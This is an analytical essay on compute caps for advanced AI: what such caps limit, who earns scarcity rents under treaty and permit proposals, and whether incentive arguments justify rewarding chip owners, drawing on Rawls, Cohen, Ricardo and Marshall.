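# Incentive arguments for rewarding AI infrastructure investment under a cap on compute

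## What a compute cap limits and who earns more under it

A compute cap is a binding upper limit on the processing power that anyone may use to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Supporters regard the most capable future systems as dangerous and want to slow or stop their development by limiting specialised chips and the calculations those chips perform, both of which outsiders can count. No government appears to have such a cap in force as of October 2026. If governments adopted one, it would affect an industry that spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres and whose investors expect a return.

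The usual defence of that return is an incentive argument that without it, nobody would build capacity that society wants. But a cap is meant to prevent some of that capacity from being built. Whether the argument still holds depends a good deal on what the cap limits and who holds the rights to the remaining compute, which the term "compute cap" doesn't specify.

### Chips, operations and what they are for

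Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Most of it comes from AI chips, which do many simple calculations at the same time. A single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers, is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Nvidia's H100 chip performs up to about 990 trillion FLOPs a second. H100-equivalents measure the processing power of any set of chips as the number of H100s that would match it.

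AI chips are too expensive to be ordinary consumer goods. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a blog essay from Astral Codex Ten, prices one H100 at $40,000. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts 16 H100s at about $500,000, or about $31,000 each.

FLOP can measure a chip's speed (operations per second) or the total number of operations in a job. Limits on training use the total. A job of 10^24 FLOP, a one followed by 24 zeros, would take 1,000 H100s a little over three weeks if the chips ran at half their top speed.

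Developers use the chips to train models and to run them. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until the model performs well. Running a model, or inference, means using the trained model to answer a question or write a program. The same chips can often do both. Frontier compute is compute of the kind and scale needed to train the most capable general models, and a cap is meant to limit it. Permitted compute is whatever the cap allows, such as running existing models or training small, narrow ones.

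### Where the limit can sit

A government can cap the number of FLOP a developer may use to train one model, the stock of chips a company or country may hold, or the number of new chips factories may make each year. These caps affect investors very differently. A cap on training runs removes one use of chips and so reduces demand for them, whereas a cap on the stock or on production reduces supply. Who gains therefore depends largely on which kind of cap is imposed.

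*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that training compute is too imperfect a proxy for risk to be the basis for deciding whether a dangerous activity may go ahead. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly suggests that compute thresholds, if regulators use them at all, may work best as an inexpensive first filter for finding developers who warrant closer scrutiny. Scher and colleagues concede much of this. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it, and compute is the available proxy.

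A fixed limit on compute also becomes looser in effect as the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it falls about threefold each year. If that continued, in roughly fifteen months a run of 10^24 FLOP would match one of today's runs of 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Regulators who are serious about the limit will therefore want the power to lower it, and anyone who buys chips under a cap has to account for that possibility.

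### Three proposals

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They have drafted an agreement, to be led by the United States and China, that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from inspectors, and smaller runs would not. Further training of existing models would be limited to 10^23 FLOP.

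This cap is low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025.

To enforce the ceiling, the draft requires monitoring of every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Someone with an unmonitored cluster could break the ceiling only very slowly. Sixteen H100s need around a week for a run of 10^22 FLOP, so a prohibited run, which is a hundred times larger, would take them about two years even at full speed.

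What happens to the owners? Scher and colleagues let existing chips go on existing and go on running current models. They considered the alternative of decommissioning the chips and the factories behind them, which would lengthen the time a defecting country needs to build superintelligence, and chose the more permissive design as a balance of costs and benefits. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely related text, spells out what that means for a data centre:

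- Within 120 days each country must locate its large clusters and move them into declared facilities.
- A planned transfer of chips needs 14 days' notice, though sales between member countries carry a presumption of approval.
- Factories may keep producing AI chips only where inspectors can track the output.
- Inspectors may restrict how fast chips compute or communicate, and where they cannot verify the use of a chip, the operator must switch it off.

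Those articles do not change who owns the chips, and they provide no payment for lost earnings. They list giving up hardware only as a possible consequence of a violation. In practice, private companies would seem to keep their chips but lose much of their control over where the chips are located and what they compute.

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, presents its recommended "Plan A" as a scenario. In it, the United States and China strike a verified deal and delay superintelligence to 2040. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) quotes the plan's passage on permits. Countries cap their total production of robots and compute, sell permits to build them to the highest bidder, and let the buyers trade the permits freely. The proceeds go to the public as a "Citizen's Dividend".

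Plan A caps economic growth at a high rate. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, report that nations use the permit system to hold growth to one doubling a year. Investors would still build on a vast scale. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), existing chips move to licensed data centres audited by both countries, where existing companies go on training and selling models under a capability ceiling that rises over time. The dividend in the scenario grows from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, which reflects the growth the scenario assumes more than the effect of permits. The scenario's authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening.

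One commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement likes the plan but not the amount of building in it. The commenter prefers a variant that heavily restricts the supply of compute, which would make chips far scarcer, and guesses that it could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

The third proposal is the closest to existing environmental policy. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, published by the World Economic Forum in February 2026, Joel Christoph models his scheme on the European Union's carbon market. A regulator decides which training runs are high-stakes and caps the total compute they can use in a given period. Developers obtain tradable permits in units of compute, and the amount each receives depends partly on how safe independent evaluators judge its work to be. Auction revenue could pay for audits and evaluation in countries that lack the capacity.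 Christoph's cap applies to all these runs combined, whereas the draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute limits each run separately. He sets no rule for the chips that companies already own.

Tradable permits would be a fairly unusual way to cap compute. Weisbach (2023), in *Regulatory Trading*, finds them widely used in environmental and natural-resource law but rarely elsewhere, with exceptions such as taxi licences and airport landing slots. Christoph himself warns against taking the carbon analogy too far. The European carbon scheme issued too many permits at first, and prices crashed. A compute market has an additional weakness, because developers might split one large run into several small ones to stay below the threshold.

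### Spending and politics in 2026

All three remain proposals. Governments currently use compute thresholds to trigger duties, and a developer who meets those duties may train a model as large as it can afford. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the EU AI Act requires developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP to carry out evaluations, among other things. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats 10^26 FLOP as the emerging standard for additional scrutiny.

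And developers can afford a great deal. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, put the four companies' planned capital spending at $725 billion, 77% above the previous year's $410 billion. Fortune reported in July 2026 that Amazon had since raised its plan to about $220 billion. Some of this money buys things other than AI data centres, but the scale explains why owners would fight over the terms of any cap.

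Calls to slow AI development have come from inside the industry. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, September 2026) summarises his three steps as outside evaluators embedded in companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. None of these steps limits chips or FLOP. Later that month President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and external auditors, which *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) describes as voluntary. A binding cap is therefore still politically distant, but an investor who expects a chip to earn money for several years might reasonably give the possibility some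 weight.

### Who earns more, and who earns less

The owner of a chip can rent it out by the hour or use it in-house. Without a cap, if the hourly price rises above replacement cost, companies order more chips, supply grows, and the price comes back down. Replacement cost is the full cost, including capital, of providing the same compute again when the present chips wear out.

A binding limit on the stock or production of chips interrupts this correction. Customers bid against each other for an amount of compute that nobody may increase, and the price can stay above replacement cost for as long as the limit lasts. The part of that excess caused by the cap is a scarcity rent, which chip owners receive because others cannot add to the supply. Similarly, a city that limits the number of taxis can make a taxi licence valuable even though the cost of driving a taxi hasn't changed.

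Who keeps the rent depends on how the government distributes permits, which are rights to hold or use a stated amount of capped compute. If it auctions them competitively, bidders will offer up to roughly the rent they expect to collect, and most of the money will go to the public. If it instead gives them free to present holders, in proportion to what they already have or use, the holders keep the rent. This second method, called grandfathering, does not lower prices for customers, because a company that could sell its free permit at the market price has no reason to charge less for compute than a company that paid for its permit.

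A government can grandfather owners without meaning to. If only new chips need a permit, the owners of old chips pay nothing and still charge the price that scarce supply allows. Plan A may well have this feature, since the passage that Growiec and colleagues quote concerns permits to build. They regard the scheme as equivalent to a tax on capital combined with a universal basic income, with ownership staying in the hands of a narrow group. That seems right for chips built under permits, but less so for chips that already existed. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Kokotajlo wants the data centres built after the deal to be destroyed if the deal collapses. This would give the older stock a further advantage, because investors in new data centres would have to price in a risk that owners of earlier ones would largely escape. However, Plan A lets so much new compute into the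 market that the rent on any one old chip might be small or short-lived.

A limit on training runs can instead lower earnings. Under the 10^24 ceiling, a cluster with tens of thousands of closely linked chips can no longer be used for the large training runs its owner paid extra to support. The owner can switch to running models, but if every owner in the same position does so, the supply of compute for permitted uses will jump. Prices may then fall, reducing earnings even for compute providers that never trained a frontier model. Growth in demand for existing models could absorb the extra supply, but it is hard to predict how fast.

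Some provisions of the draft treaty would instead tend to raise earnings. *If Anyone Builds It* classifies the design of more efficient AI chips as restricted research. A chip normally loses value when a better one appears, so if better ones stop appearing, existing chips should stay competitive for longer. The treaty would also require chips that inspectors cannot check to be switched off. Their owners would earn nothing from them, while owners of chips that inspectors can check would keep earning, perhaps at higher prices because the other chips are off.

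Under Christoph's scheme, the economic rent goes to holders of the right to train rather than to hardware owners. Chips could be plentiful and cheap while permits for high-stakes training runs sold at a high price. A data-centre owner would gain only by also holding permits, and would have to pay for them in an auction.

A ceiling on training may also enrich people who own no chips. If nobody may train a new model above 10^24 FLOP, a company that trained one earlier owns something that competitors cannot lawfully reproduce at the same scale. Customers would pay for access to that model, so its owner would receive some of the money that might otherwise have gone to chip owners. Openly released models limit this somewhat, since anyone with enough permitted compute can run them. Large AI companies often own both chips and models, so the same company could lose money on its training clusters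 and profit from the models it trained on them before the cap.

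## The incentive argument for investment returns, premise by premise

If a cap makes compute scarce and somebody earns more as a result, the government has to decide whether to leave the money where it falls. Spelled out, the incentive argument for leaving it with investors has four premises:

1. More capacity of this kind is desirable.
2. Investors will not build it without an adequate expected return.
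3. The reward in question raises the expected return on capacity that does not exist yet.
4. No smaller reward would do.

The reward can be a subsidy, a tax break, a free permit or a decision not to tax a scarcity rent.

Suppose a data centre would cost $100 million over its life, including what its investors could have earned elsewhere, and customers would pay $96 million to use it. Investors will not build it. If the public would gain a further $10 million from having the centre, a reward of $4 million is worth paying. A reward of $9 million would also persuade investors to build, but $5 million of it would be unnecessary. If customers were willing to pay $110 million, the whole reward would be wasted, because investors would build the centre anyway. A payment to the owner of a similar centre that opened last year adds no capacity, unless other investors take it as a sign of how the government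 will treat them.

People often mix this argument up with other claims that investors make:

- Desert: investors should have the return because they took risks and chose well, whatever effect the payment has.
- Ownership: the chips belong to the investors, and so does whatever the chips earn.
- Expectation: public rules led investors to count on the return, and it is unfair to change the rules after they have spent the money.

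The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* treats desert-based and libertarian principles separately from the principle that inequalities should benefit the worst-off. So if the incentive argument fails under a cap, chip owners might still have a claim based on desert or libertarian principles. A government that urged companies to build data centres and then banned their main use two years later might well owe the companies something, even if paying them would not cause anyone to build anything.

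### How much return do investors need?

The premise that investors need some return is hard to dispute. It is difficult to determine how much return is adequate and whether a lack of money is what limits construction.

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, uses a financial model to value a data centre that draws 100 megawatts of power, in ten countries and over a twelve-year life. The model counts the costs of chips, buildings, electricity, staff and taxes. For revenue, it assumes that an Nvidia GB200 chip initially rents for $10 an hour, that customers use the chips 70% of the time, and that prices fall as newer chips arrive. The owner replaces the chips every four years. At the end of the twelve years, the model adds a value for the business equal to eight times its average annual earnings before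 interest, tax and depreciation.

Money that arrives later is worth less, so they discount it at 6% a year above inflation, their estimate of what capital costs the largest technology companies. On these assumptions an American data centre is worth roughly $10 billion. They then changed one condition at a time:

| Change to the American data centre | Value lost |
|---|---|
| It opens a year late | $543 million |
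| Electricity costs twice as much | $441 million |
| It loses typical state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Moderate tariffs apply to its servers | $172 million |
| It can no longer deduct equipment costs upfront | $61 million |

Delay is expensive because a data centre of this size earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity. Most of the delay comes from waiting for a connection to the electricity grid. Tax breaks matter less, partly because chips and servers make up about 80% of the initial investment and cost much the same everywhere.

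The state tax incentives amount to a little over 3% of the project's value. If the $10 billion figure is roughly right, the company would build without them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues similarly conclude that projects that manage to get online will earn enough to do without public money in general. So their model is compatible with the claim that investors need an adequate return, but it counts against the claim that investors need these particular rewards.

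However, the model estimates what one project is worth, not how much more or less investors would build if returns changed. A tax break could move a data centre from Germany to Finland without changing the world's total capacity. The revenue assumptions are also much less certain than the cost assumptions, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge, and a fall in rental prices could make a comfortably profitable project marginal. Some tax breaks are much larger than the American ones. India's twenty-year tax holiday could save an eligible data centre of this size more than half a billion dollars, about as much as it would lose from a year's delay.

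The model also assumes that a large technology company pays from its own cash, but borrowers face stricter tests. An opinion article in The Brussels Times (2026) reports that lenders demand about 1.15 percentage points of extra interest on AI-linked debt, compared with 0.78 for investment-grade companies in general. A reward of a few per cent might determine whether a heavily indebted builder goes ahead. The same article reports that local opposition blocked or delayed some 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. A higher return would not have helped these projects much, except perhaps by letting developers offer their neighbours more.

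Revenue matters more than any of the policies in the table. In the model, a 5% rise in steady revenue adds about 8.5%, or $850 million, to the data centre's value. A cap that raised rental prices by 5% and kept them there would therefore be worth about two and a half times as much to this owner as the state tax incentives. No legislature would have to vote for that reward, and it would go to owners who had finished building before the cap as well as to those deciding whether to build.

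### The dilemma under a cap

Supporters of a cap reject the first premise for frontier compute above the ceiling, because they do not want more of it. This creates a dilemma for anyone who accepts the cap but still defends rewarding that compute on incentive grounds.

A tax break for very large training clusters may cause companies to build more of them than the cap allows, or to build clusters that they could quickly turn to prohibited uses. The tax break would then work against the cap, because inspectors would have more hardware to find and breakout time, which is how long a party that abandons the agreement would need to reach a prohibited capability, would be shorter. If instead the cap holds and the tax break causes no extra building, taxpayers have given money to chip owners, and added capacity can't justify the payment. As enforcement improves, more of the reward becomes a transfer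 of this kind.

How much investment this affects depends on the design of the cap. If governments freeze the stock of chips at its present size, the dilemma applies to every net addition. Under Plan A, governments auction permits and let compute grow quickly, so much new construction remains desirable and the ordinary incentive argument applies to it. But a company that bids for a permit presumably expects an adequate return after paying for it, so it would not need to keep the price of the permit as a further incentive.

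The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement restricts training runs. Under it, the incentive argument fails mainly for features that only very large training runs need, such as the expensive networking that links tens of thousands of chips. A cluster without those features, used to answer customers' questions, could still be worth encouraging.

A reward could also change where companies build without changing how much they build. If the world's total compute is fixed, a country that offers tax breaks may attract a larger share, leaving less for others. Each government could justify its own tax breaks as an incentive, but together they would be paying companies to change where they build without increasing the total. They would probably do better to agree not to offer them.

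An opponent of the cap can accept all this and reply that the cap itself is the mistake. Phillips-Robins and colleagues take a similar position on a proposed American moratorium on data centres, which they reject because they think a halt would give up the benefits of AI and leave the field to authoritarian states. They want democracies to do a larger share of the building, without speeding it up overall. The Brussels Times names Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang among those who resist the recent calls to slow frontier AI, and reports that Xi Jinping did not agree to a slowdown and that President Trump wanted AI "exactly where it is". Those calls were about the pace of AI in general, so these reactions are only rough evidence of what these people would think of a compute cap.

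People who hold such views can use the incentive argument consistently, because they believe its first premise. But the argument supports raising or removing the cap. It gives them no reason to pay chip owners while the cap is in place, because the payment would not produce the capacity they think the world lacks.

Someone who accepts the cap and still favours rewards needs a different object for them. There are four obvious candidates:

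- Replacement. Chips wear out, and somebody must expect to recover replacement cost if the permitted stock is to last.
- Later or other investment. Investors who see chip owners lose their returns may hold back from projects that society still wants, including compute that a rising ceiling will allow later.
- Cooperation by present holders. Owners might declare their chips and admit inspectors more readily if doing so pays.
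- Something other than general capacity, such as verification (checking where chips are and how their owners use them), safety work or running permitted compute.

A supporter of the cap can want every item on this list, so each is a way out of the dilemma. But each also changes what the first premise is about, so its defender has to argue the other three premises again for that item. For example, high prices for existing chips are a poor way to pay for verification, because an owner benefits from them whether or not an inspector sees the chips. Joel Christoph's permit scheme does better in this respect, because a developer's share of the permits depends partly on safety, which is what the regulator wants.

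### Would a smaller reward do?

Most philosophical work on incentives concerns the last premise. The political philosopher John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (revised edition, 1999), holds that inequalities must work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society, which he calls the difference principle. It allows entrepreneurs better prospects than unskilled workers if those prospects lead them to innovate and make the economy more efficient, and if the workers end up better off as a result. Rawls says a defender of the inequality has to argue something of this kind, but he does not claim that these effects actually occur.

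He also holds that the expectations of the better-off are excessive, and the scheme unjust, if lowering those expectations would improve the position of the worst-off. If lowering them would make the worst-off poorer, the inequality is acceptable, although a better arrangement may exist.

Chip owners do fairly badly on this test when compute is capped. Suppose a government taxed away half of the scarcity rent and gave the money to its poorest citizens. A chip that costs little to run and earns a great deal would still be worth running after the tax, so the supply of compute would stay roughly the same and the poorest would gain. On those assumptions, the untaxed rent was excessive. An owner could avoid this conclusion by showing that the tax would discourage replacement or some other investment that people still want, but that is one of the ways out listed above.

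G. A. Cohen raises a more radical objection in *Incentives, Inequality, and Community* (1991). His example is the British budget of 1988, which cut the top rate of income tax from 60% to 40%. Defenders of the cut said that talented people would produce more at the lower rate and that the poor would benefit. Cohen grants these facts for the sake of argument and asks why they are true. He thinks that, for the most part, talented people could work just as hard at 60% and still be much better off than everyone else. So in his view, the inequality is necessary only because the people who gain from it choose to work less without it.

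Cohen explains the point with a kidnapper's argument. Children should be with their parents, and this child will not come home unless the parents pay, so the parents should pay. A family friend could sensibly offer this argument as advice, but the same argument is disgraceful coming from the kidnapper because he makes the second premise true. Cohen proposes a general test that an argument for a policy should justify the policy when any member of society presents it to any other. He believes the incentive argument fails when a rich person presents it to a poor one, because the poor person can ask why the rich person would work less, and "because I would" is a weak justification.

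Cohen therefore distinguishes two readings of the difference principle. On the lax reading, an inequality is acceptable if the worst-off need it given how self-interested talented people are. On the strict reading, the inequality must be necessary whatever people choose to do. One of his examples is a doctor who could get £40,000 a year for a hospital post when about £15,000 would cover what the job strictly requires and any special burden it carries. Cohen argues that if she sincerely believed in the difference principle, she would take the £15,000 and leave £25,000 for other uses.

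Cohen's objection concerns people who sell their talents. He explicitly leaves aside the incentive argument for returns on capital, so applying his objection to chip owners extends it. Two of the exceptions he makes help with this. One is bluffing, where people say they will work less at the higher tax rate but in fact would not. A company that calls a tax break essential to a $10 billion project may be bluffing too.

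Cohen's other exception is for unusually burdensome work, where extra pay only makes up for a worse life. Investors have burdens too, since they give up the use of their money and may lose it. But the exception covers people who would otherwise be worse off than others, which is hard to claim for the founder of a technology company and easier to claim for a retired teacher whose pension fund owns shares in it. A tax on the rent would fall on both.

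Owners of capital are also in a weaker position than people with talent, because their reluctance is less of a fixed constraint. A government cannot easily make a reluctant surgeon operate with care, but it can buy a chip, or requisition it with compensation, and hire someone else to run it.

Samuel Scheffler, who commented on Cohen's lectures, suggested that incentives may draw out efforts that people cannot summon at will, as a runner may need competition to record his fastest times. Cohen accepted that he had not ruled this out. The reply has less force for investors, since an index fund has no morale, although the managers and engineers it pays do. Scheffler also defended a right to pursue one's own interests to some reasonable extent. Cohen accepted a modest version of that right but doubted that it could justify anything like the gap between rich and poor in Britain at the time. It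 would seem even less able to justify a rent that exists because of a safety law.

Another reply is that justice applies to institutions, not to personal choices. Rawls calls the basic structure of society the primary subject of justice, and *The difference principle*, an article about this debate, identifies extending justice to personal choices as one of Cohen's two main lines of argument. Cohen answers that Rawls himself describes citizens who act on the principles of justice in their daily lives, which would be odd if the principles applied only to institutions such as tax law. The reply probably works better for a company than for a doctor, because people commonly expect companies to seek profit within rules that the public sets. If so, the public has good reason to set those rules carefully, including the rules on who keeps the rent.

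*Incentives, Offers, and Community* (2017) instead distinguishes unequal pay that people demand from unequal pay that others offer them. Cohen criticizes the demands. In the paper's view, an offer can express the idea of society as a cooperative venture for mutual advantage.

If the talented really will not work without high pay, Cohen would often pay them, just as he would often pay the kidnapper. He calls this damage limitation. *Justice for We But Not for Me* (2009), a blog essay on his work, likewise observes that a general policy of paying ransoms may be prudent, though perhaps not one to advertise, and that prudence does not make the payment just.

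How long the reward should last depends on why the government is paying it. If justice requires the payments to chip owners, the government should protect those payments, but if it is paying to limit damage, it should look for ways to pay less and stop paying when it can.

### Is the reluctant chip owner a kidnapper?

Some owners will presumably say they will not cooperate with a cap unless someone pays them. Whether this makes them like the kidnapper depends on what they are withholding and whether they already owe it.

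An owner might demand compensation for not hiding his chips or shipping them to a country outside the agreement. If the law already requires him to declare the chips and keep them where they are, he is demanding money to refrain from creating a danger, which makes him quite similar to the kidnapper. He might answer that he is only predicting what he will do, since he would rather run the chips abroad anyway. Cohen discusses this distinction between a threat and a warning but gives it little weight. A kidnapper who would prefer to keep the child is only issuing a warning, but he is just as unpleasant to deal with.

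An owner who declines to do more than the law requires is in a different position. The government might want him to admit inspectors a year early, lend engineers to design monitoring equipment, or sell his chips outright. Unlike the kidnapper, who never had any right to take the child, this owner bought his chips lawfully, quite possibly with official encouragement, so a price for extra help looks like an ordinary sale. A published payment, open to every holder on the same terms, seems more like an offer and less like a demand than a private settlement with whichever company makes the most alarming threat.

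Foreign owners also complicate the argument. Cohen recalls that British governments in the 1960s felt they had to placate the "gnomes of Zurich", the international bankers who could punish a government for its economic policies. Nobody thought it appropriate to ask those bankers to justify themselves to the British public, because they were not part of it. A country that has not signed an agreement on compute stands in a similar relation to the countries that have. It may be behaving badly, but it has not broken a promise, and the signatories will probably have to bargain with it. Cohen leaves open how far a community extends. If superintelligence endangers everyone, there is a decent case for expecting owners everywhere to justify themselves.

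The owner's threat is also less believable than the kidnapper's because the owner shares the danger. The kidnapper loses little by keeping the child. An owner who agrees with supporters of the cap about the risk would be threatening himself and his own family along with everyone else. He might still hold out because he thinks one company's chips make little difference and the others will comply. Or he might think the danger is exaggerated, in which case his real objection is to the cap itself.

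A company would be in the most awkward position if it had publicly called for slower AI development on safety grounds and then refused to comply with a cap unless it was paid. Its position would be incoherent in the way Cohen describes, because the more sincerely people hold the moral premise of an incentive argument, the less willing they should be to make its factual premise true. A civil servant could, without embarrassment, report that the company will not cooperate without payment and recommend paying it, but the company's executives would have to explain why they had not simply decided to cooperate.

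## Returns on chips already built

When a cap prevents anyone from adding to the existing stock of chips, paying their owners more does not produce more chips. Owners can still threaten to hide their chips or turn inspectors away, but they can't threaten to withhold an investment they have already made. Economists worked out this argument for farmland two centuries ago, and most of their reasoning applies to chips under a cap, except that chips wear out and farmland lasts.

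### Land, printing presses and meteoric stones

Ricardo, in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), defines rent as what a farmer pays for the "original and indestructible powers of the soil", as distinct from payment for barns, drains and fences, which somebody had to build. In his example, the same capital and labour yield 100 quarters of grain on the best land, 90 on the second grade and 80 on the third. While there is enough of the best land for everyone, nobody pays rent for it. Once a growing population has to farm the second grade too, a tenant will pay up to 10 quarters for the best land, and up to 20 once farmers reach the third grade, although the landlord has done nothing to the soil.

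The price of grain depends on what it costs to grow on the worst land in use, which pays no rent. Ricardo concludes that high grain prices cause high rents, and not the other way round. If landlords gave up their rents, grain would cost the same and some farmers would be richer. Ricardo therefore argues that a tax on rent falls wholly on landlords, whereas a tax on all cultivated land, including land that earns no rent, raises the price of grain. The American writer Henry George built a political programme on this reasoning in *Progress and Poverty* (1879). He wanted governments to tax away the rent of land and drop other taxes, because taxing rent would not reduce the supply of land.

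In *Principles of Economics* (1890), Marshall uses an imaginary meteor shower to extend his analysis of land to machines. A few thousand stones harder than diamonds fall in one place, and no more can ever be found. The owners earn whatever the demand for cutting allows, and they bear any tax on the stones, which doesn't reduce their number. Marshall then changes the assumptions until the stones are brittle and anyone can fetch more at a steady cost. The price then stays close to that cost, and users pay the tax, because nobody would fetch new stones at a loss.

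Most machines lie somewhere between these extremes. Marshall called what an existing machine earns above its running cost a quasi-rent. The owner receives it whether or not it adds up to the purchase price. If a government taxes printing presses, the tax at first only reduces the owners' quasi-rents. Printers print as much as before, since the presses already exist and have no better use. But printers will replace a worn-out press only if they expect to make a normal profit after paying the tax. So the supply of printing shrinks as the old presses wear out, and the price of printing rises until it covers the tax.

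In a later essay, *On Rent* (1893), Marshall attributes most of the difference between rent and interest to the length of the period considered. The world's stock of chips is nearly as fixed as its farmland over a month, but over ten years it depends almost entirely on people's decisions to buy chips.

A cap fixes the maximum number of chips, much as the meteor shower in Marshall's parable fixed the number of stones. But chips wear out, so someone must keep buying new ones to hold the stock at the maximum. Dooley (1991), in *Marshall's Parable of the Meteoric Stones*, points out that Marshall's theory of rent requires a supply that does not respond to price at all. Under a cap, supply cannot rise above the maximum however much chips earn, but it can fall, because owners can switch chips off or let them wear out if they earn too little.

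### A market with five million chips

Suppose customers will pay 10 − Q dollars to use a chip for an hour when Q million chips are available. The replacement cost of a chip-hour is $2, made up of $0.50 in running costs, such as electricity, and $1.50 to repay the purchase with a normal return.

These figures are invented but realistic in size. If investors want a 6% annual return, a chip that earns $1.50 an hour around the clock for four years repays an outlay of about $46,000. That would roughly cover an H100 and its share of a building.

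Without a cap, companies add chips until the price falls to replacement cost, which happens at 8 million chips and a price of $2 an hour. If a government caps the stock at 5 million, customers bid the price up to $5. Each chip then earns a quasi-rent of $4.50 an hour, of which $1.50 repays the purchase and $3 is scarcity rent. Over 5 million chips, the scarcity rent comes to $15 million an hour, or about $131 billion a year.

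Customers lose $19.5 million an hour under the cap. Of this, $15 million goes to chip owners through higher prices. The other $4.5 million is the net value of the uses customers give up, such as answering a question that was worth $4 per hour of chip time to somebody and would have cost $2 per hour. The $4.5 million is the economic cost of the cap, and the cap's supporters presumably think the added safety is worth it. The $15 million is a transfer, which the government can redirect without loosening the cap.

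How much it can redirect depends on what owners need to keep:

| What the owner keeps per chip-hour | Chips already running | When they wear out |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $0.50 | Owners switch some off | Owners do not replace them |
| Between $0.50 and $2 | Owners keep them running | Owners do not replace them |
| More than $2 | Owners keep them running | Owners replace them, up to the cap |

If investors keep exactly $2 an hour, they just earn their normal return, so in practice a government would leave them slightly more. With a tax of almost $3 an hour, there are therefore still 5 million chips, and customers still pay $5 because the supply hasn't changed.

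A tax of $4 leaves owners with $1. They keep running their chips, so the tax may look harmless for a year or so. But they don't replace chips that wear out, and the stock shrinks until the price reaches $6, at which point 4 million chips remain and owners again keep $2. A tax of $4.80 would also reduce supply immediately, because owners would keep only $0.20, less than the running cost. They would switch off about 300,000 chips, which would raise the price enough to make the rest worth running.

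A government that mainly wants revenue might be tempted to set the tax too high. The $4 tax raises $20 million an hour at first and $16 million in the long run, compared with $15 million from a $3 tax. In the long run, the higher tax gains the government $1 million an hour but causes customers to lose $4.5 million an hour on compute that the cap permits.

So the incentive argument justifies the $2 if society wants all 5 million chips. It doesn't justify the $3, because the owners who receive it would have done the same without it.

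Someone who buys a chip after the cap arrives is in a worse position, because the price includes the scarcity rent. A new chip with four years of earnings ahead would sell for about $137,000, made up of its $46,000 replacement cost and about $91,000 for the rent. The buyer earns only a normal return at that price, so a tax on the rent would leave him with a heavy loss. He may say he needs the $3, but his purchase took the chip from another owner and added nothing to the supply. Marshall calls this reasoning circular, since the price of the stones already reflects what they earn, and complains that company promoters and special interests use it to influence legislation. The buyer might still have a fair complaint about changed rules, which is a good reason to settle the tax before many chips change hands.

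### Lifetimes, risk and a falling cap

Nobody can observe replacement cost directly, partly because it depends on how long chips last. If they last three years, recovering the same $46,000 outlay takes about $1.95 an hour, and replacement cost is $2.45 an hour. If they last six years, replacement cost falls to about $1.55.

Under a cap, chips could wear out sooner or stay useful longer. Scarcity encourages owners to use their chips more intensively, much as Marshall expected owners of the stones in his example to run double or triple shifts, and this might wear the chips out sooner. But a chip usually becomes obsolete before it breaks, and a treaty that restricts research on better chips would delay obsolescence. Ricardo made a similar point in a joke about people who admired land for yielding rent. He said that if each year's new machinery were less efficient than the old, the owners of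 the best machines would collect rent too.

If the government set the tax at $3 and chips lasted three years, owners would be 45 cents short and the stock would gradually fall to 4.55 million. A tax of $2.50 would avoid this, but would leave owners 95 cents more than they need if chips last six years. Since chips wear out over several years, a government that watched replacement orders could probably correct a tax that was too high before losing much compute. Uncertainty about lifetimes is a decent argument for a margin of perhaps 50 cents, but not for the whole $3.

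Owners could also say that the $3 pays them for risk. Marshall describes solid firms that earn 50% on their capital in a good year and little more than their running costs in lean ones, so a high return in one year proves nothing. But the risk would have to be very large to account for all of the scarcity rent. If investors see a one-in-five chance that inspectors will shut a new chip down before it earns anything, they need to keep about $2.40 an hour when it does run. They would need the full $5 only if they expected two out of three new chips to earn nothing. Higher borrowing costs matter even less, since the extra 1.15 percentage points that lenders reportedly demand on AI-linked debt would add about four cents an hour.

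These figures apply only to replacements, since the owner of a chip that is already running has taken his risk.

A cap that tightens over time also changes the $2. If 5 million chips have evenly spread ages and last four years, 1.25 million wear out each year. If the cap falls to 4 million over a year, owners should replace only 250,000 of them. If it falls to 3.75 million, they should replace none, and society needs owners to receive only their running cost that year. But anyone who buys a replacement chip will worry that the next reduction will force them to switch it off early. A buyer who counts on three years of use instead of four needs $2.45. A published schedule would help because investors could see how long each chip will be allowed to run.

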